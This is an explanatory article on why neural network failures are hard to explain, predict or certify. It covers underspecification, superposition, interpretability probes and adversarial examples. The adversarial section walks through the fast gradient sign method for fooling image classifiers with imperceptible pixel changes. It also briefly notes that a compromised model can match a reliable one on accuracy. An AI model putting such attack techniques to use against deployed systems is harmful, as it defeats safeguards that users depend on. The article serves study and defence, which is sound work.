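# Predicting and certifying neural network failures in narrow and general use

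## What does it mean to explain, predict or certify a neural network's failure?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in it, so no one writes the rules that connect input to output. Networks are now used to read medical images, help steer cars, rank job applicants and answer questions in ordinary language, and they sometimes produce wrong outputs in each of these uses. People who rely on a network may want to know why it failed, which cases it will fail on next, or how often it fails. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the other two.

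### From input to output

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the inspection company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, describes a network that sorts images. The network receives an image as a list of numbers, its pixel values, and processes them with small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant, applies a simple fixed function to the sum (often one that replaces negative results with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights w and constants b are the network's parameters, which training sets and which determine what the network computes. Large networks have billions of them. In an image network, the first layers typically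 come to respond to edges and corners, and later layers to patterns such as a dog's eye or a car wheel.

Training starts from arbitrary parameters. In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, developers supply many examples, each with the right answer. The training algorithm runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces that error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Nobody chooses the individual parameters or needs to know what each one does.

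A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Its last layer has one neuron per category, and the program reports the category whose neuron gives the highest number. If its parameters don't change, a classifier normally returns the same category for the same input.

A generative model produces new material, such as text or pictures, instead of picking from a list. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, produce text one fragment at a time, where a fragment is a word or piece of a word. The network takes in the text so far and calculates a probability for every fragment in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The same question can therefore get different answers, because each pick affects the ones after it. Operators can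 remove the randomness by always taking the most probable fragment, but the range of possible outputs is still enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different sequences of a hundred fragments, while a classifier has perhaps a few dozen possible outputs.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train such models. They first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, then refine it for use, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The result is often a general-purpose model, which is a generative model, usually a large language model, that attempts any task a user can describe. The report also distinguishes the model from the system built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters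 and access to the web. The distinction matters when somebody vouches for "the AI", because the filters may prevent failures that the model would produce without them.

### What counts as a failure

A failure here is an output that violates what the system was supposed to do on an input it actually received. Identifying one requires information from outside the network about both the intended behavior and the inputs received.

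Saying what a network is supposed to do requires a specification, a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to check an output against. "Every invoice goes into the accounts folder" is a specification if "invoice" has been defined, but "Give good advice" is too vague to be one.

Specifying the inputs requires an operating domain, the declared range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, illustrate this with a knife that its makers developed on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. In use it squashes some cucumbers, cuts unripe melons poorly and mostly fails outside the kitchen. Whether the knife "works" can't be answered without specifying the use, for example by asking how often it fails to cut a vegetable during the preparation of a meal in a private European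 household. The figure would probably be different in a commercial kitchen. For a medical network, Nessler and colleagues want the description of the domain to cover such things as the type of X-ray machine, the instructions for positioning the patient and the patients' ethnicity, in enough detail that an informed outsider could, at least in theory, collect one random case after another.

A single failure is weak evidence about a neural network's overall quality. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Testers can apparently always find a picture that the network mislabels, but users may be well satisfied if it errs on only one case in 10,000. Measuring the system's quality requires statistics over many cases, with each kind of input appearing as often as it will in use. Tests of ordinary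 software also need many cases, but usually not in the right proportions.

### Three aims that come apart

Explaining a failure means finding what in the network, its training or the input caused a wrong output that has already occurred. Predicting failures means identifying in advance the inputs that will cause them. Certifying means guaranteeing that failures across the operating domain are rarer than a stated rate, which doesn't require identifying any individual failure.

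The history of abacavir, a drug against HIV, shows that explanation, prediction and certification can each exist without the others. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in December 1998. Some patients react to it with fever, rash or vomiting, and the reaction can kill. *HLA-B\*57:01 screening and hypersensitivity reaction to abacavir between 1999 and 2016* (Mounzer, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of clinical trials that found the reaction in 3.7 per cent of 5,332 patients. Doctors could therefore learn from trials roughly how often the drug would cause the reaction, and weigh that risk against the benefits. In the early years nobody could predict which patients would react, or explain why those patients did and others didn't.

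Prediction came next, in 2002, when two research groups independently linked the reaction to one variant of an immune-system gene. *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of this link with 1,956 patients from 19 countries. Doctors tested one group for the variant and withheld the drug from carriers, and they prescribed it as usual in the other group. Skin tests later confirmed reactions in 2.7 per cent of the second group and in nobody in the first. The gene test worked before immunologists had established how the variant led to the reaction.

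They have since worked out much of the mechanism. Abacavir lodges in a groove in the protein that the gene encodes and changes which fragments of the body's own proteins a cell displays, so immune cells treat the cell as foreign. But knowing this is not enough to predict which patients will fall ill. According to *Keystone Epitope Theory*, about 45 per cent of carriers who take the drug tolerate it. In the 2008 trial, slightly under half of the carriers who took the drug had a confirmed reaction, and no patient without the variant did.

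A failure rate means little without a specification of what counts as a failure, as the same trial shows. In the group without screening, doctors diagnosed the reaction in 7.8 per cent of patients, nearly three times the share that the skin test confirmed. Mallal and colleagues add that in earlier blinded trials doctors had reported the reaction in 2 to 7 per cent of patients who were not taking abacavir.

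The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that much of the comparison with medicine carries over to neural networks. As *“Just” accuracy?* recounts his argument, doctors often cannot say how a treatment works, and accuracy established by tests matters most in a medical AI system. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* gives the example of general anaesthesia, which doctors used routinely for many years without knowing exactly how it removes consciousness. A US labelling rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, requires drug makers to state on the label if a drug's mode of action is unknown. The corresponding position in philosophy is called computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises it as the view that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if its outputs are trustworthy most of the time, whether or not anyone understands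 its inner workings.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports one reply, which is that findings from a drug trial often hold outside the trial, while a network's performance can drop badly in another hospital in the same city because the inputs there differ. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) give a second, mathematical reply in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They prove that a reliable model and a compromised one can match on accuracy and every other measure of their predictions, yet behave differently in deployment. They conclude that certification also needs evidence about how the model reaches its outputs.

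Both replies depend on a mismatch between the test cases and the cases in use. If the cases in use come from the same source as the test cases, two models with the same true error rate on that source will fail equally often, whatever goes on inside them, though perhaps on different cases. If the cases in use come from elsewhere, the test result does not apply to them, and knowing the mechanism might reveal a danger that the error rate does not. This is a reason to want explanations as well as tests, but a valid test still has value. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the choice between the two a false dichotomy and argues that thorough evaluation should happen by default and that people can discuss the need for explanation separately.

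### Three kinds of certificate

A certificate is a stated guarantee about a system, together with its conditions. The word covers three rather different things.

A statistical bound comes from testing. For example, testers might conclude that a network puts fewer than one email in a hundred into the wrong folder, using a method that gives a false bound no more than one time in twenty. Failures can occur anywhere in the operating domain as long as they are rare enough overall. The main condition is that the testers drew their cases at random from that domain and that no information about those cases had reached the developers or the training process.

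A formal proof shows, without sampling, that the network meets its specification on every input in a defined set. Someone has to write both the set and the specification as mathematics, which is feasible for "never advise a turn towards the other aircraft" but much less so for "never give misleading advice".

A regulator's approval is a decision by an authority, or a body acting for it, to permit a use after looking at evidence. That evidence may include a bound or a proof, but it may also consist largely of paperwork about how the developer worked. Nessler and colleagues criticized the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act on this point, arguing that it required a great deal of documentation but set no testable standard of quality.

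Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that an authority first fix an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. Engineers then use tests to compute an upper limit on the system's true failure rate and compare it with the acceptable probability. Their model is aviation, where a function as critical as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. They find no such figure in the AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST or the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Dividing the work between an authority and engineers seems right, whatever one thinks of their method of measurement, because tests cannot settle how many wrongly refused loans a society should accept, and setting a limit does not in itself lower the error rate.

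Certificates from tests and proofs also apply to only one version of a network. Nessler and colleagues distinguish "locked" systems, whose parameters do not change after assessment, from systems that their makers keep updating. Any update can improve some outputs and worsen others, and only a new test shows the overall effect.

### Narrow and general use

"Narrow" and "general" describe what people use a network for and how fully they have specified that use. A classifier with a narrow use and a language model with a general one can share the same design. Bengio and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading general-purpose models, has also brought large gains in image and speech recognition.

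Suppose a company instructs a language model to sort each incoming email into one of five folders, and adds software that rejects any output other than the five folder names. The specification is that the model should choose the folder a trained clerk would choose, and the operating domain is the company's incoming mail. The model is being used as a classifier, so testers can count its mistakes as they would for any other classifier. If the company lets its staff use the same model, with the same parameters, in a chat window, there is no list of allowed outputs, no declared domain, and for many requests no single right answer.

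Not everyone draws the line this way. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a paper about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) assess the model itself. They argue that properties such as learned bias and open-ended output carry over to every tool built on the model, and that tailored packaging can make such a tool look narrow when it is not. This is partly right for the five folders. The restriction removes the open-ended output but not the associations the model absorbed in training. These could still send one customer's complaint to the wrong folder more often than another's, though a tester can at least see and count such errors.

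Relins and Birks also contrast narrow with general use. A narrow system can be wrong in ways that are hard to foresee, but the definition of its task settles beforehand what counts as right. When the task, the inputs and the right answers are fixed, a test on a representative sample (cases drawn in the same way as those the system will receive) can bound the failure rate even if nobody can explain a single failure. A general-purpose model in open use has no fixed task, no stable population of inputs and often no agreed right answer, so, the argument goes, the same test proves much less.

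*A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) proposes a stricter version. It measures a system's certainty by its highest chance of error on any possible input, so full certainty means a correct output every time. It conjectures that no system can have full certainty while handling the whole range of unstructured, real-world data. A pocket calculator is infallible because its scope is so narrow. But a statistical bound requires only that failures be rare, so broad systems might still receive useful certificates even if the conjecture is true. A narrow system with an excellent test result could also still fail badly if its inputs have changed since the test.

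## Why do visible parameters not show how a network will fail?

Inspecting a network's parameters is a poor way to find its failures, even though anyone with a copy of the network can print every parameter and, given enough time, recompute any output by hand. The parameters determine the output for every possible input, but a failure also depends on the specification and on which inputs arrive, neither of which is in the parameters. Large networks are also very hard to read, even just to learn which inputs produce which outputs.

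### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a fruit packer wants a network to score the ripeness of peaches. Two sensors supply the inputs, x₁ for redness and x₂ for softness. In all the training fruit the two numbers happen to be equal, and the right score is their common value. The network uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative results with zero. Training could produce any of these three networks:

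| Network | Output when both cues are 0.8 | Output when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Output when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the three networks makes errors on the training fruit, or on any test fruit from the same orchard. Then the packer buys a variety that turns red while it is still hard, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. If the packer wants peaches that are ready to eat, the right score is 0, and the first network is badly wrong while the second is correct. If the packer is choosing peaches by colour for a shop window, the right score is 1, and the second network fails instead. If the new variety never arrives, no network fails, though the parameters are the same in every case.

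Reading the parameters is still useful. Anyone who inspects the first network can see that softness has no effect on its output, and can warn the packer about red, hard peaches. But the parameters don't show whether the packer will receive such peaches, because that depends on the fruit and the suppliers.

Training alone doesn't determine which of the three networks results either. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the error times that weight's cue. Since the cues are equal, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its arbitrary starting value. If the weights start at 0.6 and 0.2, training raises each by 0.1 and stops at 0.7 and 0.3, where they add up to 1 and the error is zero. The red, hard peach then scores 0.7. If the weights start at 0.2 and 0.6, it scores 0.3. The random starting weights therefore determine the score of a peach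 that the network has never received, and training on more peaches with equal cues would not change it.

### Many networks fit the same data

The three peach networks are a small example of underspecification, where many different networks fit the training and test data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) looked for it in networks of practical size. They trained the same design many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number software uses to generate things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then gave the trained networks an ordinary test, followed by "stress tests" on inputs that differed from the training data in chosen ways.

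The copies scored almost alike on the ordinary tests, but their scores varied more on the stress tests. Copies of an image classifier, for example, differed much more on artificially degraded photographs than on clean ones. The group found the same pattern, to varying degrees, in networks that read retinal photographs and skin images, in the early language model BERT, and in networks that predict illness from health records. Developers often treat such copies as equivalent because their test scores match, so which one they release can be a matter of chance.

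Even on ordinary inputs, two equally accurate networks can disagree often. When they disagree about an input with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so two networks that each err on 5 per cent of cases can disagree on anywhere from none to 10 per cent of cases. A bank that replaced one with the other might change its decision for one customer in ten without changing its average accuracy.

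In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks with similar accuracy disagree, using five standard datasets of measurements and small images. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time, and kept the networks whose accuracy was close to the best. They then measured the share of inputs on which at least two of these networks gave different answers. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks than varying the order of the training examples, but those networks disagreed more. The number of networks with near-best accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

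Apicella and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same input, and found that the two networks' answers could depend on different parts of that input. Similarly, the peach networks' outputs agree for different reasons before the new variety arrives. The evidence is somewhat indirect, since it comes from methods that score how much each part of an input influenced an output, and Apicella and colleagues make no causal claim about the computation inside the networks.

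Language models show the effect too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared training recipes on the assumption that the same recipe, run twice, would give the same score. To test this, the team repeated a recipe with the same text, settings and number of steps, changing only the seed. They removed the randomness from the model's answers, so any difference came from training. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the margin of error that researchers usually quote, which does not cover differences between runs. The team had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from this variation.

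Variation between seeds weakens many published comparisons. An earlier analysis of medical imaging papers estimated that in 86 per cent of those on classification, the claim to outperform a rival had more than a 5 per cent chance of being false. That analysis left out variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes it in simulations and finds that more evidence is needed to call one network better than another. The work is preliminary and takes its estimates of the variation from other studies.

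Some evidence suggests that larger models depend less on their random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from different seeds assigned to the next fragment of text. During training, the models' predictions grew more alike, then diverged sharply. In the larger models they slowly converged again, faster with greater size, but in the smaller ones they never did. Predictions converged sooner and more reliably for frequent words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words. A large model's seed may therefore have little effect on its behaviour on common text but still affect its behaviour on unusual text, for which developers have the fewest test cases.

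### Reading code and reading weights

Relins and Birks point out that a person can verify the output of a database query or a spreadsheet formula by tracing the logic of the code, but the weights of a trained model do not correspond to rules that a person can read.

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a line in its program compares the order's value with 50. If the programmer wrote "more than 50", a colleague who knows the promise can find the mistake by reading that line, before any customer places an order for exactly 50 euros. The colleague can do this because someone wrote the line to meet a stated requirement. Conventional programs also fail in ways their code doesn't reveal, such as when the requirement was wrong or the inputs were unexpected, and large programs are hard to read. But each part usually has a purpose that someone can look up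 or ask about.

The training algorithm sets a weight to 0.0137 because that value, together with all the others, reduces the error on the examples. An engineer therefore can't check the weight against an intended purpose. The number also has little meaning on its own, because infinitely many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour. In a network that uses ReLU, for example, an engineer can double all the weights and the constant that feed into a neuron, halve the weights that carry its result onward, and get exactly the same output for every input. No single weight can be judged right or wrong without the rest.

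A reader might hope to do better with whole neurons, by finding one that responds to cats and another that responds to cars. Networks rarely divide the work so neatly, because they represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition. A layer can hold three concepts in two neurons, if the neurons may take negative values, by giving each concept its own pattern:

| Concept present | First neuron | Second neuron |
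|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cloud | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean a car or a cloud, so one neuron serves several concepts. The concept "car" is also spread over both neurons. Later layers can still recover it by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching value in the car pattern and adding the results. This gives 1 for a car and −0.5 for a cat or a cloud, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The scheme works well when concepts appear one at a time. If a picture contains a cat and a car, the neuron values add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings for cat and car each fall from 1 to about 0.5. In general, the reading for a concept equals its own strength plus interference, an unwanted contribution from every other concept present, in proportion to the overlap between their patterns.

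Real networks hold many more concepts in this way. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that computes scores for 1,000 categories from a layer of 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B, a language model from 2024, calculates probabilities for more than 128,000 text fragments from 4,096 numbers. Natural inputs contain few concepts at once, which keeps the interference small.

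Researchers have built tools that separate some of the overlapping concepts. But even a perfect list of concepts would not solve the packer's problem. The packer could learn from it that an output depends on redness, but not that red, hard peaches are about to arrive.

### Small changes that flip a label

Adversarial examples are a well-studied case in which the parameters do show how to make a network fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice or care, so that a network gives a wrong answer. One example is an altered picture of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon.

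Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed with a short calculation how a tiny change can have a large effect. Take the simplest classifier, which multiplies each pixel value in x by a weight in w and adds the products to get a score, written w·x. A positive score means "panda". Now add a small change η to the image:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the score falls most when every pixel value with a positive weight decreases by ε and every one with a negative weight increases by ε. Each change lowers the score by ε times the size of that pixel value's weight. With n pixel values and an average weight size of m, the score falls by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, the effect on the score therefore grows with n.

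A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, every weight has a size of 0.01, and each value is changed by ε = 0.007, which is too small to see. If every change is chosen to lower the score, the score falls by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. An image with a comfortable score of 5 drops to −5.5 and changes category. If each value is instead raised or lowered by 0.007 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The chosen changes have nearly 400 times the effect of random changes of the same size, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of values. A network can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still be open to attack.

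A network with several layers has no single list of weights from pixels to score, but near any particular image its gradient plays the same role. The gradient lists how fast the network's error changes as each pixel value changes, and software computes it from the parameters much as it computes the adjustments during training. The attacker shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the error. Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient calculation per image.

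They tried it on handwritten digits, changing pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which left the digits readable to people. A simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6 per cent error rate got 99 per cent of the altered images wrong. A multilayer network misclassified 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. Training on altered images as well reduced its error on new ones to 17.9 per cent, but the network was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error above 86 per cent.

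If a network had no special training against such attacks, a person who has its parameters can alter almost any image slightly so that the network gives a wrong output. This is a form of prediction, but it shows only that a bad input exists, and that input causes a failure in use only if somebody sends it. Fraudsters have a reason to send altered images to a network that checks identity documents, while hardly anyone has a reason to attack one that sorts holiday photographs. Showing that no such input exists requires a mathematical proof, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

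### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers can produce adversarial examples at will but still disagree about their cause. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. They argued that designers build deep networks mostly from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output, as they do in a linear model. An attack derived from a linear approximation works on deep networks, and plain linear classifiers are just as easy to fool, which supports this explanation.

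*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear account. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. The path between them crossed many regions, and paths in the direction of the attack tended to cross more than paths in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account. The result rules out exact linearity, but neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so the network might still be linear enough for the small effects to add up.

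In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a different explanation, based on the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that predict the category but that people don't use. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, so that it tends to point to the right category. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features.

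Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They picked a wrong category for each training image, altered the image slightly until an existing network assigned it to that category, and changed the label to match. A person would see mislabelled pictures, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, it should have scored about 10 per cent, the rate for guessing. It scored 63.3 per cent when they picked the wrong categories at random, and 43.7 per cent when they gave every image in a category the same wrong label. A network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3 per cent.

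The 43.7 per cent score from the fixed swap is the stronger evidence. With random labels, a trace of the visible features might match the new labels and help the network a little, and a later analysis found a small effect of this kind. With the fixed swap, the visible features point to the wrong category in every training picture, so learning them would lower the score on normal photographs. The network must have learned something else that holds for real images. The result also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another, since networks trained separately on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features. But Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to explain every case. They cite adversarial examples, built by another researcher, that do not use such features and from which a new network learns nothing useful.

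If they are right, an adversarial example is a failure only under certain specifications. When a network is required to predict the labels of photographs from the same source, a faint texture that predicts them well is a legitimate cue, and using it improves accuracy on the usual test. But if the network must give the label a person would give, including on altered images, depending on the texture is a defect that the usual test doesn't detect. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world and whether using them is a mistake. It also reports experiments in which people shown certain kinds of adversarial images agreed with the machine's labels well above chance, so the difference between human and machine features may be less sharp than it looks.

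Recent work investigates whether superposition is the cause. In the example with two neurons, a cat and a car in one picture disturbed each other's readings. An attacker can cause such interference deliberately by slightly activating many concepts that overlap with the target, in a combination no natural image would produce. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 neurons. Networks that stored more features were more vulnerable, except for a dip at one arrangement of the features. Training the networks against attacks also reduced superposition. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so in ResNet-18 they could check only the effect of this training, using an indirect measure of superposition.

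Stevinson and colleagues went further by predicting attacks on small networks with a known arrangement of concepts. They calculated the most damaging change and compared it with the one that a standard attack program found. The similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. The share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. Attacks on larger image classifiers, most of which they had fitted with an artificially narrow layer, also showed the predicted structure. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that other causes can do so without it.

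The data explanation and the superposition explanation are compatible, since the first concerns which patterns a network learns and the second how it stores them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combines them by arguing that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question, and Gorton and Lewis found no widely accepted explanation either. If superposition turns out to be the main cause, Gorton and Lewis expect an unavoidable trade-off, because a network of a given size could then resist attacks only by representing fewer concepts.

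## Can interpretability tools predict failures in advance?

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. An explanation can fit every case used to build it and still be wrong, just as all three peach networks fitted the training fruit. A fair way to test whether an explanation can predict failures is to check its predictions on inputs that weren't used to build it. Several groups have run such tests since 2025. The tools often beat guessing, but many do worse on unfamiliar inputs, and simpler methods sometimes match them.

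### Forecasting which rule a network follows

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept strings of brackets that satisfied two rules and reject strings that satisfied neither. The counting rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened, so it accepts (()) and rejects ))((. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings that satisfied both rules or neither. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 new strings that satisfied only the counting rule. Sixty-six networks accepted all of them, while 28 rejected at least nine in ten.

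Li and colleagues tried to forecast how each network would classify the new strings without using those strings. In a transformer, components called attention heads set how much each position in a text contributes to the calculation at another position. The team looked for heads whose weighting distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Of the networks that rejected most of the new strings, 68 per cent had such a head.

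A forecast should also beat simpler forecasts. Li and colleagues compared theirs with one based only on training settings, such as the number of layers. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On networks with familiar settings, the settings-only forecast scored higher, at 0.95 against 0.85 for the forecast based on heads. On networks with an unfamiliar combination of settings, the settings-only forecast fell to 0.54 and the one based on heads fell to 0.73.

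The presence of these heads was a good sign that a network followed the nesting rule, but did little to explain why it did. Li and colleagues made the heads weigh every position equally. If the heads helped to apply the rule, the networks should then have followed it less well. This happened with one type of head, but with another type the networks followed the rule better, so those heads had been interfering with it. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, so an engineer who ran the experiment only on familiar strings would have thought that the heads hardly mattered.

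The experiment shows that evidence from inside a network can be used to predict its behaviour on a new kind of input. But the team had hundreds of comparable networks and knew beforehand which two rules to tell apart. Developers of a large language model usually have neither advantage.

### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution, a common way to explain a classifier, scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For a photograph, the scores form a heat map over the pixels. One method computes the scores from the gradient of the output rather than the gradient of the error. Another replaces part of the input with a neutral value, such as a grey patch, and measures the change in the output.

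The method works on the first peach network, ReLU(x₁). For a peach with both cues at 0.8, the gradient is 1 for redness and 0 for softness, which correctly implies that a red, hard peach will get a high score. Suppose instead that the network computes ReLU(x₁) − 10·ReLU(x₂ − 0.9) and no training peach has a softness above 0.9. The second term is zero for all of them, so either method again gives softness an attribution of 0. But a peach with both cues at 1 scores 0 instead of the predicted 1. Attribution describes the network's behaviour around the inputs examined, and a threshold just beyond them can make the forecast wrong.

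In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran a basic test of whether heat maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced trained networks' parameters with random ones and drew the maps again. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but some popular methods gave nearly the same picture as before, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the photograph.

High test accuracy doesn't make a model's importance scores more dependable. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) compares many methods and finds no general link between their accuracy and the stability of their explanations, meaning how little the explanations change when analysts repeat the work with small variations.

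### Probes for right and wrong answers

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations (the values its neurons produce for one input) to predict something about that input or the network's upcoming output. Probes don't require an understanding of how the network works.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, before it had written a word. They gave the model thousands of trivia questions, recorded one layer's activations at the end of each question, and then marked the answers. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction w. A new question with activations h receives the score

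(h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A higher score means that a correct answer is more likely.

Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions. Without further training, they reached 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in. On school mathematics problems they scored 0.50 to 0.60, close to guessing. A method that used only the question's wording did slightly better on trivia for five of the six models, but reached only 0.66 to 0.71 on the city questions. The activations therefore seem to hold some information about upcoming errors that the wording does not, at least for factual questions.

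Probes can also predict programming failures. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether the program a model is about to write will pass its tests, compared with 0.66 for a prediction based on the length of the request. Prediction is harder when the model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, reached an AUROC of only 0.64, while a small neural network given the same activations reached 0.76. This is a practical problem because leading models now often reason at length before they answer.

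The mathematics result suggests that a probe can learn signs of success that hold for one kind of question only. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowledge of the model's mechanism helps. In one of their five tasks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to say whether a price lay between two bounds. Changing how the prompts wrote the currency lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent. Three ways of predicting its errors had these AUROCs:

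| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its own output | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Ordinary probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Counterfactual simulation predicts whether a model will answer a new prompt correctly by testing an intermediate result the task needs, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. Earlier experiments identify the activations that carry this result. The researchers copy these activations from the new prompt into the model while it processes a familiar prompt that it answered correctly, and check whether the output changes as the copied result requires. They repeat this with several familiar prompts. If the copied result usually has the right effect, the model has probably computed it properly and will answer the new prompt correctly.

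This method gave the best forecasts in eight of ten settings with altered prompts. But it needs a tested account of how the model does the task, which researchers have mainly for simple tasks. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, where Huang and colleagues knew little about any shared mechanism, the model's output probabilities gave better forecasts, scoring 0.810 against this method's 0.785.

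Huang and colleagues, who forecast single answers from one model, found that the causes of a behaviour were its most dependable predictors. Li and colleagues, who compared many networks, found useful predictors that worked against the behaviour they predicted. Both results are a reason to check a tool's forecasts directly, regardless of what experiments have shown about causes inside the network.

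### Learned dictionaries of features

Probes test for concepts that researchers have listed in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find a network's concepts without such a list, by undoing superposition. In the earlier example with two neurons, a car produced the values −0.5 and 0.87. A successful autoencoder would turn these into three numbers: 0 for cat, 1 for car and 0 for cloud.

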